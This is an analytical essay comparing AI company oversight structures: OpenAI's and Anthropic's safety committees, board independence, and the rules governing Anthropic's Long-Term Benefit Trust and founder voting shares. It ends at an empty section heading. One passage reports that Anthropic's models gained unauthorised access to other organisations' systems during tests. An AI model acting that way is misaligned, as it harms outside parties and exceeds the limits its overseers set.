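Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee with two members, Narasimhan and Liddell. Reuters' account of Anthropic's stock market filing, published by KSL, doesn't mention the committee having the power to stop a release. A Delaware board can delegate some of its powers to a committee, so the two directors may have more authority than the press has reported. But no attorney general has secured any such authority, and the board could presumably take it back.

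Members of OpenAI's committee may consider only the mission when they deal with safety, while members of Anthropic's must balance the mission against other interests. Anthropic's members can still recommend a delay, but a colleague could legitimately answer that the delay would cost too much.

Anthropic's arrangement has some advantages. Both members are full directors of the company and can vote on its decisions, while Kolter and Christiano can only observe OpenAI Group's board. The trustees elected Narasimhan and probably Liddell, and management cannot remove directors the trustees elect. Most of the directors who could change the OpenAI committee's authority are also directors of the company.

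The incidents of 2026 don't clearly favour either company. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its own models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests, though Not For Private Gain describes OpenAI's incident as more serious. It isn't clear whether Anthropic's committee existed when its models did this, or whether anyone reported the breaches to it.

The two structures would differ in practice if only two directors wanted to stop a launch. At OpenAI, two committee members might be able to block it by persuading one more, depending on an unpublished voting rule. At Anthropic, as far as is publicly known, they would have to persuade two more directors on a full board of seven, and the trustees could help them only by replacing the one other director they can freely change.

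## Who sits on the board: safety expertise, independence and excluding the chief executive

Critics who want a safety committee usually ask for "independent experts" to sit on it, and they often add that the chief executive should stay off it. Expertise, independence and the chief executive's exclusion are separate demands, and a company can meet one and fail the others. An expert may work for the company or own its shares, and an outsider with no ties to it may not understand a safety test.

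### Safety expertise

A safety committee gets most of its information from management, so its members have to notice what a briefing leaves out. Suppose staff report that a new model failed a hacking task in all 50 attempts. A specialist would ask how much computing time each attempt had and whether the testers had disabled the model's refusals for such tasks. A member without that background might conclude that the model can't hack.

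The table lists the members of three oversight bodies in late 2026, assuming that nobody has left without an announcement.

| Body | Members and backgrounds | AI safety researchers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) | Zico Kolter (machine learning), Paul Christiano (AI alignment), Paul Nakasone (military and cybersecurity), Adam D'Angelo (technology business), Nicole Seligman (law) | 2 of 5 |
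| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Buddy Shah (global health), Richard Fontaine (national security), Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar (law and policy), Ben Bernanke (economics), Christopher Stubbs (physics) | 0 of 5 |
| Anthropic's safety and risk committee | Vas Narasimhan (medicine), Chris Liddell (finance and government) | 0 of 2 |

OpenAI's committee has become more expert. When the board created it in May 2024, its only specialists were employees. Kolter joined that summer, and OpenAI said his research covers AI safety and automated ways to test how robust models are. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop the standard method of training models on human feedback, according to the OpenAI Foundation. He has since tested frontier models for the US government.

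Anthropic's Trust has moved in the opposite direction, though only one of its original five trustees, Christiano, worked mainly on technical AI safety. Jason Matheny ran the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, while Shah and Kanika Bahl ran charities working on health and poverty. Zach Robinson ran Effective Ventures, a charity close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has long worried about AI. TheWrap counted at least two trustees with ties to the movement. Bahl and Robinson left in January 2026, when Anthropic (2026) announced Cuéllar's appointment, and Shah is the only original trustee who remains.

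The new trustees are more eminent and less specialised. Bernanke chaired the US Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis. Stubbs helped discover that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. Cuéllar, a former judge on California's supreme court, has the most relevant experience, having co-led the state's working group on frontier AI models.

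Anthropic's descriptions of the Trust don't quite fit its membership. In 2023 Morley and colleagues called the trustees "experts in AI and ethics". Anthropic filed its prospectus five days after CNA reported Stubbs's appointment, and the cover still lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise trustees are meant to have. But when Anthropic announced Bernanke's appointment, it summed up the trustees' experience as global health, national security, law, policy and economics.

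Still, there is a good case for generalists. The trustees choose directors and give advice, and a former central banker probably knows more than an alignment researcher about picking people who will cope with a crisis. When Cuéllar joined, Shah argued that AI is changing economies and the balance of power between countries, so the Trust needs people who understand those things.

Specialists are also more likely to have conflicts of interest. The field is small, and many of its best people have worked for one of the leading companies or might want to. Christiano has worked at OpenAI, served as an Anthropic trustee and is now a director of the OpenAI Foundation. If every member had to be a safety researcher, the committee would be made up of people who used to work together.

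Research on banks suggests that the kind of expertise directors have matters. *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2014) compared US banks before and during the crisis of 2007 and 2008. Banks whose independent directors knew more about finance did slightly better before the crisis and much worse during it. The researchers concluded that the financial experts had supported taking more risk, which looked sensible for stockholders at the time. People who have succeeded in an industry may be comfortable with its risks, so a director who has built popular AI products doesn't meet a demand for safety expertise.

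Eminent directors also need to spend enough time on oversight. Henry Kaufman, a famous economist known for gloomy forecasts, chaired the risk committee at the investment bank Lehman Brothers, but the committee met only twice in 2006 and twice in 2007. Lehman failed in September 2008.

A body that rules on releases needs at least two safety specialists, so that one resignation does not leave it with none. A body that only chooses directors could manage with one, or with a paid adviser who reports to the trustees. Anthropic's Trust has no specialist member, and the company has not announced such an adviser.

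A rule that "members shall have relevant expertise" is too vague to check, since almost any successful person has some. A better version would require at least two voting members to have spent five years researching or testing the safety of AI systems, and would give the company 90 days to fill a vacancy. It should also require the company to publish each member's record and the number of meetings held. Without these requirements, the company could count a cybersecurity career as AI safety, appoint the expert as an adviser without a vote, or choose someone too busy to read the board papers.

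### Independence from the company and its business

Stock exchanges have long tested whether directors are independent. Under Nasdaq's rules, a director fails if the company has employed them in the past three years or has paid them more than $120,000 in a year for anything other than board work. A director can also fail because of business between the company and the director's own firm, but only if the payments exceed 5% of the recipient's revenue. A director's firm could therefore buy $1 billion of services every year from an AI company with $20 billion in revenue without the director failing that part of the test.

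The board must also decide that a director has no other relationship that would interfere with independent judgment, but the directors make that decision about their own colleagues.

These rules exist mainly to protect stockholders from managers who run the company for their own benefit. A venture capitalist with a large stake can serve that purpose well. On a safety committee, the same person would lose money whenever the committee delayed a launch, so a demand for independence has to require independence from the company's commercial success as well as from its management.

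Not For Private Gain found that six of the OpenAI Foundation's ten directors as of early September 2026 had business interests connected with OpenAI or its industry.

- Altman has put money into companies that work with OpenAI or supply it, such as the fusion company Helion Energy.
- Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models.
- D'Angelo runs Quora, whose chatbot platform Poe is a major OpenAI customer.
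- Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres.
- David Vélez and Robin Vince run the banks Nubank and BNY, both of which buy OpenAI's services.

OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general that most of the company's directors would be independent. Altman is the only employee on the board, so the company meets that condition if independence only means not working there. Not For Private Gain rated it "potentially noncompliant" because of directors' other ties, but the agreement lets the company's board judge whether an outside interest matters. OpenAI seems to think buying its products does not. The agreement reserves the audit committee for independent directors, and Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands Board With Fintech, Banking Leaders Ahead Of Potential IPO* reports that Vince will chair it.

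OpenAI could defend these choices. A bank has a lot to lose from unreliable AI, so its chief executive may be demanding about safety. BNY's purchases may also be trivial to both companies. A commercial tie also does not determine how a director will vote. D'Angelo was one of the four directors who dismissed Altman in 2023, when Poe already offered OpenAI's models.

Still, D'Angelo's position is awkward because he sits on the SSC. If the committee delays a model, Poe has to wait for it like everyone else. Directors usually handle a conflict by leaving the room for the decision, but D'Angelo's conflict arises with nearly every important release. Replacing him with someone who doesn't resell OpenAI's models would cost the company little. (It would also remove the only remaining director who has ever voted against Altman's leadership.)

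### Two boards with almost the same members

The OpenAI Foundation is supposed to supervise the company, but nine of its eleven directors also sit on the company's board, so they have to judge, as directors of the charity, decisions they made as directors of the business. In *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, says that with this overlap "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

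The attorneys general limited the overlap slightly. Under conditions announced by the Delaware Department of Justice, the nonprofit had until late October 2026 to ensure that at least two of its directors, including the SSC's chair, were not on the company's board. Kolter was the only such director for most of that year. In July the OpenAI Foundation announced that Vélez and Vince would join both boards, which cut the share of its directors who were not on the company's board from one in eight to one in ten.

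OpenAI appears to have met the deadline about seven weeks early by appointing Christiano in September. He is a director of the nonprofit but only a non-voting observer at the company, and Stokel-Walker still described him that way on 19 November. In its announcement, the Foundation mentioned the commitments made to the attorneys general but did not say that his appointment fulfils the duty.

Christiano is a much stronger choice than the duty required. The Foundation could have met the condition by picking a retired executive with no interest in safety. The weakness is that only two of the nonprofit's eleven directors, Kolter and Christiano, don't sit on the company's board. If the nonprofit's board decides by majority, replacing the company's directors takes six votes, so the two would need four more from people who sit on the company's board.

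The overlap keeps directors informed about the company because they attend its meetings. A separate board that met a few times a year could easily miss things. But directors can also stay informed by observing the company's meetings without voting, as OpenAI already lets Kolter and Christiano do. The Foundation could give the same access to six nonprofit-only directors, who would form a majority on a board of eleven.

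### Independence at Anthropic

Anthropic's trustees are separate from the company in most respects. According to Anthropic, they have no financial stake in it and are paid only for their time.

Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people in this way is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thought the founders' part in choosing the first trustees could either help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. Bernanke will also contribute to Anthropic's economic research. People who work with a company's staff can come to see themselves as colleagues, which could make it harder for him to replace directors whom those staff admire, as he may one day have to do.

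The company's own board is less separate from management. Daniela Amodei, who chairs it, is Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister. She sits on the nominating committee, which must agree to the Trust's choice for the seventh seat. Nasdaq's rule that this committee must be independent does not apply, because the Trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a controlled company. The Trust's power was designed to let outsiders choose directors, but this exemption gives a member of management more say in the choice.

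Anthropic can answer that a founder knows the company well and that its lead independent director, Reed Hastings, provides a counterweight, but Hastings could do so without Amodei on the committee. Critics could ask Anthropic to follow the ordinary Nasdaq rule voluntarily, as many controlled companies do for at least some committees. Compliance would be easy to check because listed companies disclose who sits on each committee.

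### Whether independent directors make a difference

Studies of ordinary companies give little reason to expect much from independence alone. *The Non-Correlation Between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance* (Bhagat and Black, 2002) compared the balance of independent directors and insiders on the boards of more than 900 large US companies with each company's profits and stock returns over several years. Companies that had done badly tended to add independent directors, but this did not seem to improve their results.

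The study measured gains to stockholders, though, and a safety committee exists partly to give up some of those gains. In *Corporate Governance in the 2007–2008 Financial Crisis*, Erkens, Hung and Matos (2012) looked at 296 financial companies in 30 countries and found that those with more independent boards had worse stock returns during the crisis, partly because these boards raised more new capital. The new capital made the companies safer for creditors at the stockholders' expense, so a regulator might have been pleased with these boards even though they did badly by the usual measure of stock returns.

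Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, came closer to measuring safety. They scored more than 70 large US banking groups on the standing of their risk managers and on the directors overseeing them. The score included whether the chief risk officer was among the bank's best-paid executives, how often the board's risk committee met, and whether its members had banking experience. Banks with higher scores before the crisis had fewer bad loans and a lower risk of extreme losses during it. Cautious banks may have been more likely to hire powerful risk officers, so stronger risk management may not have caused the difference. But much of the score measured staff and activity, which a company doesn't get merely by appointing respectable people.

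Boeing is a more direct example because its directors oversee a product that can kill people. Its board had no committee devoted to aircraft safety when two of its 737 MAX planes crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In 2019 the board created one and chose Edmund Giambastiani, a retired admiral, to lead it. Stockholders sued the directors, and the settlement required Boeing to add a director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety.

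In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers had not put back the bolts that held it in place. The next month, a group of experts convened by the US aviation regulator reported that Boeing's senior managers and other employees saw the company's safety culture differently. By then Boeing's board had had a safety committee for more than four years. The committee may have prevented other accidents, though we can't know what would have happened without it. But even with the right title and a serious chairman, it did not find out, or did not fix, what was going wrong on the factory floor.

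A demand for independence should name the ties it forbids, because a company that only has to declare its directors "independent" can choose a definition they already meet. For an AI safety committee, a reasonable version would exclude anyone who has worked for the company in the past five years, owns its shares, or runs a firm that invests in it, supplies it or resells its models. The rule should also cap how many members can sit on the company's board and require the company to publish every exception.

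### Keeping the chief executive off the committee

A chief executive on a safety committee helps to judge launches they have already approved. The other members may also hold back, and an employee worried about a model will find it harder to raise their concerns in front of the boss. When OpenAI formed its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024, Fortune noted that Altman's place on it might draw scrutiny. He left the committee that September.

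Altman still has a lot of influence over what reaches the committee. Stokel-Walker reports that once the Safety Advisory Group has recommended safeguards, Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The committee can overrule that decision, but it starts from a conclusion the chief executive has already reached. The staff who write the committee's briefings work for him, and he can set the launch date.

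Altman also remains on the boards of both the nonprofit and the company. The nonprofit's board can change the committee's authority and choose its members, so he may be able to help decide who reviews his decisions, unless he has to stay out of such votes. OpenAI has not published a rule on this. Someone who wants to exclude the chief executive should therefore ask about the board above the committee too. If Altman were removed from the nonprofit's board, he would still have a seat on the company's board, where he could make his case as chief executive.

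Excluding the chief executive deprives the committee of some information. Altman knows what OpenAI has promised customers, what competitors seem to be planning and which projects are short of computing power. In 2024 the committee also lost its five employee members, who knew the models far better than the directors did. If the remaining members never heard from Altman or employees like these, they would be independent but badly informed.

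Audit committees, which check a company's accounts, have already solved much of this problem. US law has required their members to be independent since the early 2000s, so a listed company's chief executive cannot sit on its audit committee. Executives come to meetings to present figures and answer questions. The committee then usually meets the outside auditors without management, so an auditor can privately report a dispute with the finance chief. A safety committee could do the same by hearing Altman's case for a launch and then talking to the safety team without him.

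A rule excluding the chief executive from the safety committee should bar all executives from being members, voting, or attending the part of the meeting where members decide. The committee should meet the heads of safety privately before each major release, and the chief executive should have no vote on its membership or powers. Without these provisions, a company could remove the chief executive from the committee but still invite them to every meeting as a guest, or give the empty seat to a close ally.

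At Anthropic, neither Dario Amodei, the chief executive, nor any other executive is on the safety and risk committee. But Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen nothing in the prospectus that explicitly requires the company to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. Keeping the chief executive off a committee does little if he can release a model without consulting it.

### Shareholder proposals for AI committees

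Investors in listed companies have proposed changes to boards at annual meetings. Votes on these proposals are usually advisory, so directors can ignore even a majority, though they are usually reluctant to. Support for AI committees has been low. In 2024 a proposal for a new board committee on AI at Amazon won roughly 10% of the votes. A milder proposal at Alphabet, to add AI oversight to the existing audit committee's duties, won about 7%.

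Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half of its votes. If both opposed the proposal, about one in seven of the other votes supported it. That is a higher share than in the overall result, though the proposal was still heavily defeated.

Shareholder proposals asking for a report on the company's use of AI did much better in the same year, winning nearly 38% of the vote at Apple and about 43% at Netflix. Investors can want to know more about AI without wanting to redesign the board, and large fund managers generally leave decisions about committees to the directors. Companies could also easily reply that an existing committee already covered the subject.

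The reply is fair, because a new committee of the same directors would have satisfied the Amazon proposal without adding expertise or independence. Investors might do better to ask a company to name the directors responsible for AI safety and publish their qualifications and commercial ties. This is similar to the disclosure that won more support, and it would give critics something specific to object to at the next election of directors.

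Such a campaign would be harder at Anthropic. The founders' share carries 50.1% of the general vote, so no ordinary proposal can pass if they vote it against. A proposal that won 40% of all the other votes would get about 20% in the official count.

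## Who can change or override the structure

Public investors can't change how Anthropic is governed by winning an ordinary vote, but its founders, employees and trustees may be able to. A governance structure restrains the people who made it only if they can't easily undo it, but if nobody can undo it, any mistakes in it become permanent.

Suppose a company's trustees help stop a launch that would have earned $5 billion. If a simple majority of stockholders could abolish the trust, angry investors might do so within months, and trustees who foresaw this would probably not object to the launch. Now suppose the trustees have stopped attending meetings, or have begun electing their friends as directors. Trustees who choose their own successors are unlikely to fix this themselves, so someone outside the trust needs a way to step in. It is very hard to write a rule that lets outsiders correct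 negligent trustees but doesn't let investors punish trustees for blocking a launch, because investors who are losing money will often sincerely believe that the trustees are incompetent.

Anthropic regards its Trust as an experiment, which is a reason to keep some way of ending it. The company's outside lawyers, Morley and colleagues, wrote that they built in flexibility because the arrangement was so new, and described the stockholders' power to act without the trustees as "a kind of failsafe". But the investors who can end the experiment are among the people whose influence the Trust was supposed to limit.

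### Three ways to amend Anthropic's Trust

The trust agreement, the charter and the main contracts between the Trust and the company all used the same amendment procedures in 2023. This presumably stops anyone from getting around a strict rule in one document by changing another. Morley and colleagues described three routes for changes that could materially alter the Trust or its rights:

- The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change.
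- The trustees and the company's directors could agree on one, but only until the trustees gained the power to elect most of the board.
- A supermajority of stockholders could make a change without the trustees' consent. The required majority would grow over time.

The second route presumably closed in November 2024, when the Trust became entitled to fill three of the five board seats. After that, the trustees would largely have been agreeing with directors they had chosen.

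The first route, in which trustees agree to weaken their own powers, gets little attention because it looks harmless. But trustees have other jobs and depend on the company for information, and the company can argue that refusing would scare off investors. In October 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) counted only four trustees in five seats and did not list Cuéllar. If the trustees decide by majority, three people could consent on the Trust's behalf.

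The third route caused the most argument. The lawyers explained that the threshold would rise because Anthropic would learn from experience, and because commitment would matter more as its technology became more powerful. This is sensible for an untested design, because a company can correct early mistakes while the stakes are fairly low. But the schedule depended on dates, and nobody knew in 2023 how fast AI would improve. If dangerous models had arrived before the higher threshold did, the Trust would have been easiest to override just when people needed it.

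### The 2024 argument that the Trust may be powerless

In 2024 AI Lab Watch, a blog about the safety practices of AI companies, argued that stockholders might be able to overrule the Trust whenever they disliked what it did. Anthropic had said only that stockholders could change the Trust if "sufficiently large supermajorities" agreed. Without a number, outsiders could not tell whether stockholders could use this power routinely or only in rare emergencies. The blog also suspected that a few investors, perhaps including Amazon and Google, held much of the stock, which would make a supermajority easier to reach.

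The blog's best point was that stockholders might never have to use the power, because trustees who know that investors can remove their authority may avoid provoking them. Anthropic relied on the same effect in its case for the Trust, since it expected directors to behave differently because the trustees could remove them. If the threat of removal influences directors, it should influence trustees too.

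How much the threat of an override influences trustees depends on what investors would have to do to carry it out. Getting 75% or 85% of votes for anything contentious is difficult, and the campaign would be public enough to embarrass the company. But a high threshold protects the Trust mainly because investors usually disagree with one another, and they would disagree much less if the trustees cost all of them a lot of money at once.

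AI Lab Watch also treated Anthropic's silence as evidence, arguing that publishing a few percentages would be easy, so the company was probably hiding them because they looked bad. This turned out to be weaker than the rest of the argument, because companies often keep investor agreements private out of habit, and the thresholds that later came to light were fairly high. Based on the public information about shareholdings, AI Lab Watch tentatively concluded that the threshold was reasonable.

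Commenters on the post disagreed about how to treat uncertainty. One thought that few boards and similar bodies are effective, so outsiders should assume a new one is mediocre until they see a lot of evidence to the contrary. The commenter added that a company doesn't deserve the benefit of the doubt just because such evidence is hard to provide. Another asked whether these bodies fail because their rules are bad or because people don't use good rules properly. The first commenter meant the latter. That is the more worrying answer, because even a perfect trust agreement would then be little evidence that the trust works.

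The second commenter also complained that critics were attacking Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules without proposing better ones. They suggested offering a large cash prize for designs and paying people to look for weaknesses in new structures and test them in organisations where less is at stake. This seems right, and part of the problem is that critics had not settled what they wanted. AI Lab Watch itself accepted that someone might need to override the Trust if it collapsed or acted illegitimately, and mainly objected to the secrecy.

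### Where the override is written

The first public figures for the vote needed to change the Trust's position came from the LessWrong post on Anthropic's 2024 charter. The threshold was 75% of the votes until November 2025, a year after the Trust gained the right to a board majority, and 85% after that. This fits earlier statements by Anthropic's lawyers that the threshold rises over time.

In October 2026 loops read Anthropic's charter, amended a few weeks earlier, and found nothing that would let stockholders override the Trust. One section allows the Trust's Class T stock to become ordinary common stock, which would end the Trust's power over the board, but the conversion needs the Trust's consent as well as a supermajority of several classes of shares. loops concluded that any way to dismantle the Trust must be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

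Anthropic may have changed the charter between 2024 and 2026. Both readings may also be right, if the charter requires the Trust's consent but the trust agreement obliges the trustees to give it once enough stockholders have voted for a change. The failsafe the lawyers described would then exist without appearing in the charter.

Delaware law makes this second explanation more plausible. The board normally proposes a charter amendment, and stockholders then vote on it. A class of stock also gets its own vote on an amendment that would harm its rights. The Trust holds all the Class T stock, so it could ordinarily veto such a change, and the directors it elects might refuse to propose one. Investors who wanted a failsafe against hostile trustees would therefore have had good reason to put it outside the charter.

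The Trust could also lose influence without any amendment. loops found that the charter refers to a Voting Agreement that the Trust is party to, and noted that this unpublished contract might require the Trust to appoint directors in certain ways. Stockholders often sign such agreements to guarantee each other board seats, and this one may have done only that. But if it limited whom the Trust could choose, an amendment threshold of 85% or even 100% would not have protected the Trust from that limit.

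### How large a holding blocks a change

Blocking a supermajority vote takes much less stock than winning one. If a change needs 75% of all votes, anyone with more than 25% can stop it. If it needs 85%, more than 15% is enough. A holder with 20% of the votes could therefore block a change after November 2025 but not before.

Amazon has agreed to cap its stake at 12%, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Even if all of that stock carried votes, Amazon could not have blocked a change alone at either the 75% or the 85% threshold. With a second partner of the same size, it would have had 24%, which is enough to block a change at 85% but just short of enough at 75%.

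The higher threshold protects the Trust from investors who want to end it, but it also lets a smaller group block repairs to it. If the trustees became corrupt and 84% of votes favoured replacing the Trust with something better, the change would fail. That is acceptable if corrupt trustees are much less likely than greedy investors, which Anthropic's founders evidently believed.

The seven founders were well placed to block a change. Financial Express reports that each would hold about 3.2% of the Class A shares after the flotation, or roughly 22% between them. That would be enough to block a proposal needing 85% of the Class A vote, even if the founders had no special stock. But they have pledged 80% of their Anthropic equity to charity. If they gave away that much and lost the attached votes, they would have only about 4.5% between them.

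They can keep the votes, however. Dario Amodei holds irrevocable proxies, or permissions to vote someone else's stock, over about 4.6 million shares. Those shares belong to donor-advised funds, accounts that let donors recommend grants to charities. They are a tiny fraction of the company, but the same method could work for larger gifts.

### The founders' share

Under Anthropic's Class F share, the founders' votes do not depend on how much stock they own. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compared the seven drafts of Anthropic's prospectus and found that the first left control with the Trust and had no founder share, which a later draft introduced. Before the prospectus became public, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic wanted to protect its leaders from pressure by outside shareholders,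 and that those leaders had never had extra voting power.

The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* reports that Dario Amodei owned only about 2% of the company, one of the smallest holdings of any founding chief executive to take a company public in recent decades. Special founder stock is common, though. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock.

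Many companies give founders shares with, say, ten votes each, so the founders' power shrinks as they sell or as the company issues new stock. Anthropic's founders instead hold a single Class F share that carries 50.1% of the general vote on any date the company sets for counting votes. Doubling the number of Class A shares would not change that percentage.

A majority of the founders normally directs the Class F share, but Libnanews, in its account of the final prospectus, reports that some decisions need more than a majority. Four founders can therefore carry an ordinary stockholder vote but may not be able to carry every vote. If the founders can't reach a majority, the share generally follows the split among Class A votes. For example, if only six of the seven founders remained and they split three to three, and Class A holders voted 60% in favour of a proposal, the Class F votes would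 also divide 60 to 40. The outcome would then depend on the Class A shares held by the public and the founders.

The share has no expiry date, but it ends if the group has fewer than three eligible founders for 90 consecutive days and a 450-day transition then passes, about 18 months in total. The company then takes the share back without paying for it. Dissolving the founders' company can also end the share, according to Libnanews.

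These rules allow the founders' voting power to become much more concentrated before it ends. Founders drop out if they quit, die, sell too many shares or are removed for cause, The Straits Times reported from an earlier draft. Giving stock away is less likely to remove a founder, since Lichtenberg reports that a founder can part with 98% of their shares and keep a say. The share survives as long as three founders remain. If four of the seven left, the other three would have the same 50.1% that the seven started with, and two of them, as a majority, could decide most stockholder votes.

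The exit rules also leave it unclear whether founders can choose their successors. The Straits Times described the trigger in the September draft as two or fewer founders "or their successors" remaining. If founders can choose who succeeds them, the arrangement could outlast all seven of them. Libnanews, writing about the final version, mentions only eligible founders. The wording may have changed between versions, or one reporter may have left out a detail.

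### Whether founders and employees can overrule the Trust

Anthropic also created Class E stock for employees other than the founders. The shares have no economic value and, according to the prospectus cover, carry votes "only on certain limited matters", which the cover does not list. Mowshowitz concluded from the full prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and that the founders would otherwise largely run the company for as long as they stay.

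His reading fits what else is known about the shares. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that the company redeems Class E for nothing at the same time as Class F. Ending the employees' votes when the founders leave would be odd unless the two groups were meant to vote on something together. A joint override would also explain why Anthropic needed a separate class, since employees who own Class A shares can already vote on ordinary matters.

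Published accounts of the final prospectus do not fully confirm Mowshowitz's claim. Libnanews reports that the Class T share has its own conditions for amendment, separate from ordinary stockholder votes, but does not specify the conditions or who can meet them. The reported 50.1% applies to matters that stockholders generally decide, and changing the Trust may not be one of them. KSL reports that Anthropic has planned for a future without the Class T stock, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", so the company expects that the Trust could lose its power. Mowshowitz is probably right about who could take that power away, but the size of the majority they would need is much less clear.

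The table shows why the size matters. It assumes that the flotation kept the old thresholds, which it may not have done, and that no separate employee vote applies. After the flotation, the seven founders have about 61.3% of the general vote, with 50.1% from the Class F share and 1.6% from each founder's own stock. All other Class A holders have about 38.7%. The third column shows what would change if only Class A votes counted.

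| Threshold | Share of other holders' votes the founders would need, if Class F counts | The same, if only Class A counts | Could other holders do it without the founders? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 75% | About 35% | About 68% | No if Class F counts; otherwise only with about 97% of their own votes |
| 85% | About 61% | About 81% | No |

The founders' position is strong on either assumption, because other investors could hardly ever end the Trust without them. The founders would also need considerable outside support to end it, but much less if Class F counts, particularly if the threshold fell. The figures count people who do not vote as voting against, so an 85% threshold would be harder to reach than it looks if many small investors did not vote. Financial Express's figures for the founders include options, so their actual votes may be slightly lower at first.

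If employees do have a say, Anthropic has given them a formal way to apply the kind of pressure that defeated OpenAI's board in 2023, when staff could only threaten to leave. Anthropic's founders might have to win an employee vote. An employee who worked on the disputed safety tests might be better informed than any outside investor, and could vote against the founders without resigning.

But employees also own valuable stock and work for the founders. If the Trust's directors had stopped a profitable launch, many employees would have financial and personal reasons to oppose them. A secret ballot would ease the social pressure but not the financial incentive. Still, Anthropic's staff may care more about safety than typical investors do.

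### Who gained and lost power in the flotation

The founders gained the most. They had no special votes before, but they now hold a majority of the general vote, and new stock can't dilute that majority. They probably also have a large part in any decision to override the Trust.

Ordinary investors lost their influence or never had any. According to the prospectus, Class A buyers "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a stockholder vote. Amazon and Google hold Anthropic's non-voting Class N shares, so large commercial partners are no longer likely to gather a supermajority against the Trust, which was one of AI Lab Watch's worries. If they sell those shares to an unaffiliated buyer, however, the shares generally become Class A, and the buyer could vote them.

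The Trust gave up free choice of its fourth seat, as discussed earlier, but it is now much better protected from investors. Under the 2023 rules, the change to the fourth seat should have needed either the trustees' agreement or a supermajority override. Nobody has reported a dispute, so the trustees presumably agreed. They may have thought that seven founders who had built the company around safety were better partners than public shareholders, and they may well have been right. The change is also the clearest example so far of the first route to amendment, in which the body being weakened consents.

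The Trust's position also strengthens if the founders leave. Class E disappears along with Class F, so a joint override by founders and employees would have to end or be replaced. Anthropic's structure therefore protects the Trust more in the long run than while its founders are in charge, and nobody knows how long they will stay.

If the Trust lost its stock, the company would still be a public benefit corporation. KSL reports that directors would have to follow the provisions on the public benefit purpose even if someone not bound by Anthropic's mission obtained the Class T share. This protection is modest, because directors only have to balance that purpose against other interests. Since 2020, Delaware law has also let a simple majority of voting stock approve dropping public benefit status, unless the charter requires more. The board would have to propose the change first, but a board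 chosen by the share's new owner might be willing to do so.

### Devices that make change harder

Requiring the governing body's consent to changes is the strongest protection against outsiders. The OpenAI Foundation must consent to most new stock that votes for directors, so investors who wanted to dilute its control would have to persuade it first. But its board overlaps so much with the company's that the company's directors can in effect consent on its behalf. The protection therefore depends on how independent the people consenting are. A consent rule also lets a body that has gone wrong block attempts to fix it.

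Rising thresholds don't depend on the trustees' courage, but they work best when votes are spread among people with different interests, and worst when one group holds most of them. Anthropic's 85% threshold was a serious obstacle when no investor or group of founders had a majority. A group with 50.1% of the votes would already have more than half of what it needs. Anyone asking for a supermajority should also ask which classes of stock count towards it, and should prefer a rule that excludes management's special shares or requires a separate majority of everyone else.

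A duty to notify a regulator is much weaker on paper than a duty to get its approval, since the company can make the change anyway. But at OpenAI, directors must tell the California Attorney General before materially changing the authority of the Safety and Security Committee, which gives an official with legal powers time to object and makes a quiet change risky. No attorney general has the same role at Anthropic. Its charter requires the company to notify the trustees before certain important actions, but trustees who are about to lose their power may have no one to pass the warning to. Public notice would be more useful, because journalists, employees and legislators could respond.

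Unlike the other devices, a delay gives investors little reason to attack a good committee over a single decision, while still letting them get rid of a bad one. For example, investors might want to remove a committee because it is blocking a launch planned for March. If the removal takes effect a year after the vote, the launch still needs the committee's approval, and by the time the committee is gone, the product may be out of date or the safety problem fixed. Sweden protects its constitution in a similar way by generally requiring parliament to pass an amendment twice, with an election in between.

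Anthropic's structure contains delays, but they mostly protect things other than the Trust. The 450-day transition postpones the end of the founders' power, and the staggered board that follows slows investors who want to replace directors. KSL describes staggered boards as a once-popular defence against hostile takeovers that most large American companies have since dropped in favour of annual elections. A comparable delay before anyone could weaken the Trust would help protect it from the founders as well. But a collapsed or corrupt Trust would also stay in place for that period, so the rule would need an exception for emergencies, and the company would be tempted to call any serious dispute an emergency. Letting a court decide what counts as an emergency, instead of the company's directors, would limit that temptation.

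Having public stockholders makes some changes harder. The Legal 500 reports that the founders of the internet company Cloudflare are defending a lawsuit in Delaware after trying to add founder control seven years too late, and that investors have also challenged a plan to preserve Zuckerberg's control of Meta. Anthropic created its founder share before the public owned any stock, so public buyers knew about it when they invested. If the founders now tried to take more power, public stockholders could sue. But they would have much less reason to object to a change that took power from the Trust and raised the share price.

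## Oversight bodies that a parent company or owner could end

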